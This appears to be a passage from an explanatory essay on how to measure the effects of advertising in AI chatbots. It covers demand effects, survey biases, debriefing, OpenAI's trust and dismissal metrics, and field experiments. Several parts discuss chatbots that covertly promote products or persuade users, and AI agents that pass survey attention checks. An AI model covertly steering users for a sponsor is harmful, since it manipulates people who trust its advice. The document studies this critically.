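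Researchers can't observe this motive directly, but they can estimate how much it could affect behaviour. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) created demand effects on purpose. They told one group that they expected participants to do more of something than usual, such as working or investing, and told another that they expected less. If any hint in the ordinary study is weaker than these statements, behaviour without demand effects must lie between that of the two groups.

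Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 participants, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In a stronger version, researchers told participants that they "will do us a favor" if they do more, or less, than usual, and the average gap was 0.6 standard deviations. Participants can therefore change their behaviour considerably to please researchers, but they seem to need a much plainer request than most studies contain.

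A chatbot study could use the same method by telling some users of each chatbot that the researchers expect high manipulation ratings, and telling others that the researchers expect low ones.

| Average perceived manipulation | Researchers expect low ratings | Researchers expect high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising chatbot | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.9 | 3.2 |

In the worst case, demand would lower the ratings of one chatbot and raise those of the other. The true difference would then be at least 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3 and at most 3.8 − 2.9 = 0.9. Because 0.3 is above zero, demand effects of this size couldn't explain the whole difference.

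The rise of 0.36 standard deviations in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment falls between the typical gaps for weak and strong demand. That comparison is very rough, because de Quidt and colleagues mostly studied games and tasks with money at stake rather than opinions about a chatbot. The card also told people the chatbot's goal, not the researchers' goal. A participant eager to help might have deliberately gone along with the chatbot or resisted it, depending on what they thought the experiment was for.

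### Evidence that demand effects are small

The best-known test with survey questions found almost no demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random share of them what the researchers were trying to show. In one, people chose between news articles, and some learned beforehand that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their party.

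On average, knowing the hypothesis did not change the results. Even offering people 25 cents to confirm it had no consistent effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reached the same conclusion with participants from Prolific, the website that Tang and colleagues used, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

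These results are reassuring partly because most people in a real study know less than the participants in these tests did. Someone in an experiment on chatbot advertising usually sees only one version of the chatbot, so they can't easily work out what the researchers are comparing it with.

Demand effects may also look small because participants weren't paying attention. In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, many participants couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list even though they had just read it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses this argument. If it is right, demand effects could be larger in studies with more attentive participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr screened out inattentive people and kept the card on the screen for ten seconds, and 79.1% of those who saw the fuller card remembered the chatbot's intent.

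Mummolo and Peterson suggest that deceiving participants may often be unnecessary, but their evidence doesn't support dropping the cover story from a study of hidden advertising. People who learned the hypothesis in their experiments still read the same article or looked at the same headlines, whereas telling people about a hidden advertisement changes the thing under study, because the advertisement is no longer hidden. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows how much difference such knowledge can make.

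Small demand effects also do not rule out question-order effects. Someone who is not trying to please the researchers may still trust a chatbot less after a question about advertising, because the question reminds them that chatbots can advertise.

Researchers can also check whether participants are answering to please them by asking again weeks later. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable to it or balanced. The favourable version's effect on attitudes was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts that long, but it might explain part of the decline, as could forgetting.

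In the same study, one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by only 0.034. Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how rarely persuasive conversations happen in ordinary use, so it isn't clear evidence of demand effects. The chatbot had instructions to raise the subject only in passing, and 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation in which it came up.

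### Answers that make people look good

People may also give answers that make them look sensible or decent, regardless of what they think the researchers want. This is called social desirability bias. In a chatbot study, people may understate the chatbot's influence because it is embarrassing to admit that it talked them into a purchase. They may also overstate how much advertising they noticed, because noticing it sounds shrewd.

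Comparing randomly assigned groups removes this bias only if it is equally strong in each group, and a disclosure can make it stronger in the group that sees it. Admitting that a pleasant chat about policy changed your mind isn't embarrassing, but it can make you look gullible if you had read that the chatbot had secret instructions to change it. Some people who saw the fuller card may have been persuaded and not admitted it, which would make the disclosure look more protective than it was.

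An anonymous online survey makes it less embarrassing for shoppers to admit that a chatbot influenced them. Embarrassment affects their answers even less if they have to give something up to show that it didn't. A shopper who wants to look independent can easily claim that the chatbot had no effect, but it is harder to give up a product they want just to support that claim.

### Why answers in the same survey agree too well

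A bad mood, a habit of using the low end of every scale or a general dislike of chatbots can affect all of a person's answers and inflate the correlations between them. This is called shared-method bias (or common-method bias), and it can affect results such as the link that De Freitas and colleagues found between rating a message as manipulative and wanting to quit the app.

A simple model shows how large it can be. Suppose 60% of the variation in each of two scores reflects the opinion it is meant to measure, 20% reflects a general habit or mood that affects both, and 20% is random error. If these sources are independent of one another, then

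observed correlation = 0.6 × true correlation + 0.2

Two unrelated opinions would appear to correlate at 0.20, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.38. A more reliable questionnaire doesn't solve the problem, because a consistent bad mood also counts as reliable variation.

An outside influence can affect several answers at once. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who already supported the policy rated the chatbot as warmer and less manipulative, although it had the same instructions for everyone. In their model, perceived manipulation was 0.94 points lower for someone who fully supported the policy beforehand than for someone who completely opposed it. This difference was larger than the effect of the fuller disclosure. In a shopping study, people who already like Samsung may similarly find a chatbot that promotes Samsung both friendlier and more honest.

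Comparing answers with something recorded outside the questionnaire avoids much of this problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a three-item scale to measure how much people had argued with the chatbot in their heads, and also searched the chats for phrases that showed open disagreement. People who had disagreed openly averaged 4.58 on the scale, and the rest averaged 3.61. The correlation is only about 0.19, partly because the chats were short and just one person in ten used any of the phrases, but people's habits in using rating scales can't have inflated it.

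Shared-method bias doesn't explain the 0.62-point rise in perceived manipulation, because it doesn't create differences between randomly assigned groups. It is less certain that the disclosure reduced persuasion by making people more aware of the chatbot's intent. People gave their final view of the policy before reporting that awareness in the same survey, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr don't claim to have established that greater awareness caused the reduction.

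### What happens after the debriefing

Researchers who deceive participants normally have to debrief them, which means telling them the truth afterwards and usually giving them a chance to withdraw. Tang and colleagues told participants that the products were not paid placements, disclosed the chatbot's instructions and let people withdraw with full pay.

If the chatbot gave bad advice, the researchers also need to correct it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people used what they thought was a helpful cybersecurity chatbot, but for the last two of five tasks the researchers switched to one that gave wrong advice. Afterwards the researchers presented the correct advice to participants and only then asked them to sign the real consent form. Anyone who refused still got paid, and the researchers deleted their data.

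The right to withdraw is ethically important, but it can bias the results if the angriest people are the most likely to use it. Suppose 60 people rate their trust in an advertising chatbot at an average of 5 out of 7, and five who rated it 2 withdraw after the debriefing. The average rises to about 5.3. Researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group. The Michigan experiment included withdrawals in its 21 exclusions without counting them separately.

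Debriefing can also affect later studies. Many people on sites like Prolific take part in research regularly, and someone who has just learned that a chatbot was secretly advertising may be more suspicious of the next one. A pool of such participants would detect hidden promotion more often than the public does.

Finally, people don't always take in what researchers tell them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, about a fifth of those who saw the fuller card didn't remember the chatbot's intent when asked minutes later. To estimate the effect on people who did take it in, the researchers divided the average effect by the difference in recall between the two groups that saw a card, which gives 6.66 / 0.777 = 8.57 points. This assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who didn't remember it.

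People may also skim a debriefing without taking it in. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by 5.2 percentage points after ordinary persuasion. If a fifth of these people had missed the message, the drop among the rest would have been about 6.5 points. A short comprehension question after the debriefing would show how many people missed it.

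## From experiments to commercial products

In late January 2026, about two weeks before ChatGPT began showing advertisements, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,085 American adults online. In *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*, Ipsos reported that 63% expected ads to make them trust AI search results less. Two months after the survey, OpenAI wrote that its advertising test was having "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Both findings could be accurate, although they seem contradictory.

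### Predicted trust and measured trust

The people Ipsos surveyed were predicting their own reactions. People often overestimate how strongly a future event will affect their feelings, partly because being asked about the event makes them think about little else, whereas someone using ChatGPT to plan a dinner party is mostly thinking about the dinner.

The Ipsos question also didn't measure how far trust would fall, so someone whose trust would slip from 6 out of 7 to 5.9 could truthfully agree that ads would reduce it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*, 27% of people agreed strongly that ads would reduce their trust, 36% agreed somewhat and 24% disagreed.

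Survey results also vary with the question asked. Johnson (2026), who runs the research company Outward Intelligence, reported in *I'm one of America's top pollsters and I've got a warning* that 41% of American adults called AI ads intrusive, 26% found them helpful, and 33% said it depended on how personalized the ads were. Nearly half thought ads would undermine a chatbot's credibility.

People may also have been imagining a different kind of advertising. Ipsos described OpenAI's plan as paid placement "in the ChatGPT responses", which sounds like an advertisement blended into the answer, but OpenAI puts labelled cards below the answer. A person could consistently distrust an answer that a company paid to influence and not mind a card below it.

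Finally, Ipsos surveyed adults in general, only a little over half of whom had ever used AI search. If 55% had used it, at least a third of those users expected to lose trust, even if every non-user did too ((63 − 45) / 55 = 33%). The share among users could be far higher.

A company that surveys its current users misses everyone who has left. Suppose 900 users rate their trust in a chatbot at 5.1 out of 7 and another 100 rate it at 4.1, for an average of 5.0. Advertisements then lower everyone's trust by 0.1, and the 100 least trusting users leave. The remaining 900 now rate their trust at 5.0, so the company could truthfully report that average trust had not changed, even though every user's trust had fallen.

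### What OpenAI has not published about its trust metrics

OpenAI's March update doesn't define its trust metrics, which could be survey questions, records of behaviour or both. It also omits how many people the metrics covered, whether OpenAI compared users who had ads with similar users who didn't, and how small a drop OpenAI could have detected. In August, OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong", again without figures. This is a weaker claim than "no impact", because a score can fall and still be strong.

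In March, few users had seen many ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* quotes a report that OpenAI showed ads to only a portion of its American users early in the test. Companies that monitor ChatGPT by sending it many prompts also found very few ads that spring. In *ChatGPT Ads Went From 0.03% to 14% Overnight*, Garg (2026) reports that on most days before 26 May, fewer than five responses in 10,000 contained an ad. That day, the share rose to 14% worldwide and 47.7% in the United States.

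Another tracking company, cloro (2026), found ads in 0.42% of responses in April and May, about ten times Garg's figure. But its American figure for 26 May, 49.1%, was similar to Garg's. These companies choose their own prompts, which may not resemble ordinary conversations, so the size of the jump is more informative than the exact percentages.

If OpenAI averaged its trust metric over all users, this low exposure would have hidden almost any effect:

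change in the average = share of users who saw ads × change among those users

If 5% of users had seen ads and their trust had fallen by half a point, the average across all users would have fallen by only 0.025 points. For ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5, a study would need about 56,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small. OpenAI has more than enough users, but it hasn't said how many it measured. If it compared only people who had seen ads with similar people who hadn't, the drop would not be diluted.

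### Dismissals

ChatGPT users can close an ad, and OpenAI records how often they do. It said in March that dismissal rates were low. In June, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, its executives told reporters that dismissals had halved since February. OpenAI's written updates from March and August don't give a rate, so the fall could have been from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Reports also differ on what had halved. eMarketer's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions* describes it as the number of users who close ads, and Crozer's *OpenAI Wants You to Treat ChatGPT as an Ad Channel* (2026) as the share of people who do. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says ChatGPT users are dismissing ads 50% less often since February* (2026) refers to the rate at which users dismiss ads. These measures can give very different results, because someone who sees 20 ads and closes one counts as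 a user who closes ads but has dismissed only 5% of them.

According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI treats the fall as a sign that its ads have become more relevant. They may well have, since OpenAI had months of feedback to learn from. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* describes a later study by the search company SE Ranking, which still found that about one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt's topic. Without a comparable figure for February, the study doesn't show whether relevance improved.

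Dismissals can also fall by almost half when the ads are no better. Suppose 1,000 people each see one ad. A hundred of them dislike advertising and close 20% of the ads they see, while the other 900 close 2%. That makes 20 + 18 = 38 dismissals, a rate of 3.8%. If the hundred then leave, pay for a plan without ads or opt out, the rate drops to 2%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the ads. OpenAI lets free users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

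Users may also learn to ignore the cards, since scrolling past one takes less effort than closing it. If people close only the first few ads they see, the dismissal rate will depend on how many they have already seen. The number of ads also changed. On 14 June, about a week before the Cannes briefing, cloro found them in only 0.05% of responses. The mix of users may also have changed as OpenAI added countries.

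OpenAI could test the relevance explanation by randomly assigning users to either its February system for choosing ads or its current one, and showing both groups the same number of ads. A lower dismissal rate for the current system would be good evidence that its ads are more relevant. It would not be evidence of trust, because a user can find an ad for hot sauce relevant and still suspect that the company influenced the chatbot's recipe.

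### Clicks, retention and satisfaction prompts

In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), OpenAI describes a click as a potentially meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helped someone. It can be, but people also click by accident, out of curiosity, or because they don't realize they're clicking an ad. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, some participants mistook product links for references. A company that made its ads look more like references might get more clicks by exploiting users' trust in its chatbot.

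Low click rates are an equally ambiguous measure of trust. Search Engine Journal reported that early ChatGPT advertisers had a click rate of about 0.91%, compared with an average of 6.4% on Google Search. Users may have distrusted the ads, stopped reading before they reached them, or already found what they needed in the answer.

Retention, the share of people who keep using a product, at least measures a choice that requires users to give something up. According to Crozer, OpenAI says that ads haven't measurably changed how people use ChatGPT. But people keep using services they distrust if the alternatives are worse or more expensive. In Johnson's poll, 40% of people chose free AI with ads and only 8% would pay a monthly fee to avoid them. Johnson points out that those 40% may be unwilling to pay rather than comfortable with ads.

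Usage data alone can miss a fall in approval, because people may use a product more while liking it less. Chain Store Age reported a survey of 1,008 American consumers in which seven in ten said they had increased their use of AI to search for products and brands over the past year. But the share who found AI more helpful than traditional search had fallen from 82% to 54%.

Companies can also ask for a rating inside the product, for example with a thumbs-up button or a question after a conversation. This reaches real users during or just after the conversation, but the people who respond may be unusually pleased or annoyed. They may also be rating the help they got rather than the advertising. In the e-book experiment, the sales pitch didn't lower people's ratings of their overall experience, so thumbs-up ratings probably wouldn't have revealed it.

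OpenAI is exploring a stronger method for measuring whether ads increase sales, a question advertisers care about. In October 2026 it said it was working with three measurement companies on geographic experiments, in which an advertiser runs ads in some regions but not in others and compares sales, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). One of the companies, WorkMagic, had already reported a statistically significant increase in sales for a wellness brand called Dose.

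The same design could measure trust. OpenAI could withhold all ads from randomly chosen users or regions and ask everyone the same questions, including people who had stopped using ChatGPT. Outsiders can't easily do this. Advertisers receive only aggregate results, and Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that they can't see the search queries OpenAI's system writes to match ads to conversations.

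### Experiments with real customers

The best-known field experiment on chatbots and sales is now mostly of historical interest. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human or a bot. When customers weren't told they were talking to a bot, it sold as much as the company's proficient salespeople and four times as much as its inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%.

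That effect is very large, and it comes from real purchases. But customers in 2019 had little reason to expect a fluent bot on the phone, so the disclosure surprised them. An AI label made no detectable difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 2026 experiment, where almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Luo and colleagues also disclosed only that the caller was a machine, which differs from disclosing a hidden commercial interest, because anyone who receives a sales call already knows that the caller wants to sell something.

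A more recent field experiment, *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), used a live travel-planning chatbot run by an American startup. From November 2024 to April 2025, each of 282 users got a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic, one instructed to be neutral and expressionless, or one given no instructions about tone. Users of the enthusiastic chatbot wrote longer messages than the other two groups. Users of either the enthusiastic or the neutral chatbot bought more subscriptions than users whose chatbot had no tone instructions.

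Enthusiasm therefore can't fully explain the extra sales. The groups also averaged fewer than 100 people, only some of whom bought subscriptions, so a handful of purchases could make a large difference. The users were paying for the chatbot itself, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a chatbot that promotes another company's products.

Companies that own the platform can run much larger experiments. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a ten-week test by Meta with nearly 35,000 advertisers. Meta trained an AI model to write ads, using the click rates of past ads as the measure of success. The new model raised clicks by 6.7% compared with an earlier one. An experiment with 30 people per group could not detect a change that small. But the test used ads on Facebook rather than in a chatbot, and it measured clicks, so it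 can't show whether people trusted the new ads more or were just more tempted by them.

### Imagined subscriptions and a simulated ChatGPT

Some laboratory studies closely imitate commercial products without involving real customers. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026), published in *Psychology & Marketing*, reports four experiments with about 1,000 people recruited through Prolific. The experiments examined whether users would accept advertising as a way to pay for chatbots.

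In their first experiment, Americans imagined that ChatGPT was offering them new plans. Given a choice between a limited free plan and a paid subscription, 66% chose the free plan. When the researchers added a plan with ads, 70% chose it, 18% chose the free plan and 12% chose the subscription. Even among the 33 people in this group who already paid for an AI service, 18 chose the plan with ads.

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla attribute this to the compromise effect, a tendency to prefer the middle option. But the plan with ads also came with the latest AI and full capabilities, which the free plan lacked, so it would be sensible to choose it for a better chatbot at no charge even if it weren't the middle option. By contrast, OpenAI added ads to the free plan that real ChatGPT users already had.

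The preference was also fragile. In the second experiment, the researchers added a fourth plan, with fewer ads and a low fee, and asked people to rate how desirable each plan was. The free plan averaged 52.6 and the free plan with ads 51.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who already paid for AI strongly preferred the ad-free subscription. A company would have expected many of its subscribers to switch to ads if it relied on the first experiment, but most of them to stay if it relied on the second.

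The other two experiments used a simulated ChatGPT with British participants. In one, 208 people searched for discounted clothes and saw a text, image or video ad. The three groups rated the search as almost equally engaging (2.40, 2.41 and 2.35). However, the "video" was a still picture, and with about 70 people per group the experiment could have missed a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

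In the last experiment, 228 people did three searches and watched three unskippable ads, each lasting 6 or 30 seconds. The ads ran before or after all the searches for some people, while for others an ad delayed the results of each search.

| Average engagement | 6-second ads | 30-second ads |
|---|---|---|
| Ads before or after the searches | 2.85 | 1.94 |
| Ads that delayed each result | 2.16 | 2.46 |

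In Rosendo-Rios and Shukla's study, longer ads produced more engagement only when they delayed the results. Averaged over ads that did and didn't delay the results, engagement was lower with long ads (2.20) than with short ones (2.51). The researchers emphasize the increase and suggest that AI companies explore longer ads, but ChatGPT's standard cards don't delay answers, and the ads it shows during image generation fill a wait users would have had anyway.

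None of the four experiments recorded whether people bought anything or trusted the chatbot's answers, so they are better evidence about how people react to plans and interruptions than about whether advertising makes people doubt a chatbot's advice.

### Who takes part, and whether they are people

Most experiments on commercial chatbots use paid online panels. Regular participants may have learned from earlier debriefings to be wary of hidden promotion, but they have an incentive to hurry, which would make them less likely to notice it. The typical participant in Rosendo-Rios and Shukla's first experiment finished in two minutes and earned 70 cents. Researchers could find out which tendency is stronger by repeating a panel experiment with a random sample of a chatbot's users.

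Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) found that 34% of the people they surveyed on Prolific had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. AI can also complete surveys on its own. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and bots.

Automated answers usually make differences between groups look smaller. If 20% of the "participants" are bots that give the same trust rating to every chatbot, a true difference of half a point will appear as 0.4. Tests of whether people notice promotion could go wrong in the opposite direction, because a bot that reads the text of a web page won't overlook a small "Sponsored" label. If 20% of people notice the label but a fifth of the sample are bots that always find it, the result will be

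0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36%

Attention checks can't solve this if the bots pass them. A more reliable approach is to have some participants do the study in a supervised room and compare their results with the online group's. Recruiting customers whose identity and purchases a shop can verify would also help.

### One session with a cheap product

A single-session experiment can overstate how much a chatbot influences people in daily life because everyone in it encounters the promotion. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week study, the subject never came up for many people in the covert persuasion group. A single session can also understate influence that builds up over many conversations. People who see the same brand promoted every week also have more chances to notice the pattern. Randomly assigning people to months with or without promotion would capture both how often they encounter it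 and how its effects change over time, as long as the researchers also follow up with those who quit.

Chatbots can probably steer people more easily when the products are cheap. Most readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment preferred a dollar to their e-book, and few people would do much research before choosing something they value so little. Someone buying a laptop is more likely to read reviews elsewhere, which should weaken the chatbot's influence, although being steered would cost them more.

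Invented brands have a similar effect, because people have no experience with them to compare with the chatbot's praise. But an unknown name may seem suspicious where a mention of Samsung would not. To measure these effects, researchers could have people spend their own money on real products at a range of prices and record how many they return.

The test chatbot is usually unfamiliar as well. Participants have never used ReadMentorAI before, whereas they may have used ChatGPT for years and found it helpful. Because people have had little time to build trust in a new chatbot, experiments could understate how readily they follow a familiar one and how betrayed they would feel if it turned out to be working for a sponsor. With participants' consent, researchers could use a browser extension to add promotion to the chatbots participants already use.

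### Other countries and newer models

Tang and colleagues studied only Americans, as did Salvi and colleagues, and OpenAI's March report on trust covered a test that was running only in the United States. By October, ChatGPT's ads were available in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. There is no general reason to expect people elsewhere to be more or less trusting. Their trust may depend on how familiar they are with online advertising, how strictly their country regulates it, and how clearly "Sponsored" translates.

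People in some countries use the ends of rating scales more than people in others, so differences in average trust scores between countries may not reflect differences in trust. It is safer to run the same randomized experiment in each country and compare the effects of promotion, which removes much of the difference in how people use the scales. Researchers would still need to check that the translated questions mean the same thing.

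The models and ad formats also change faster than researchers can publish. Experiments on older models probably understate how smoothly current ones could blend a product into an answer, but companies could train newer models to refuse instructions to deceive shoppers. OpenAI's March report predates the jump in ads in May and the advertiser-sponsored agents that OpenAI began testing in September, so its users had not yet rated conversations with a chatbot that works openly for an advertiser.

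Researchers can tell whether users or models have changed by repeating the same experiment every few months with the latest models and keeping one old model in every round. If people become harder to steer even with the old model, the users have changed. If only the results for new models change, the models are responsible. The old model should be one that researchers can run themselves, because companies often withdraw models. DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, two of the five models in the e-book experiment, would be suitable because anyone can download them.
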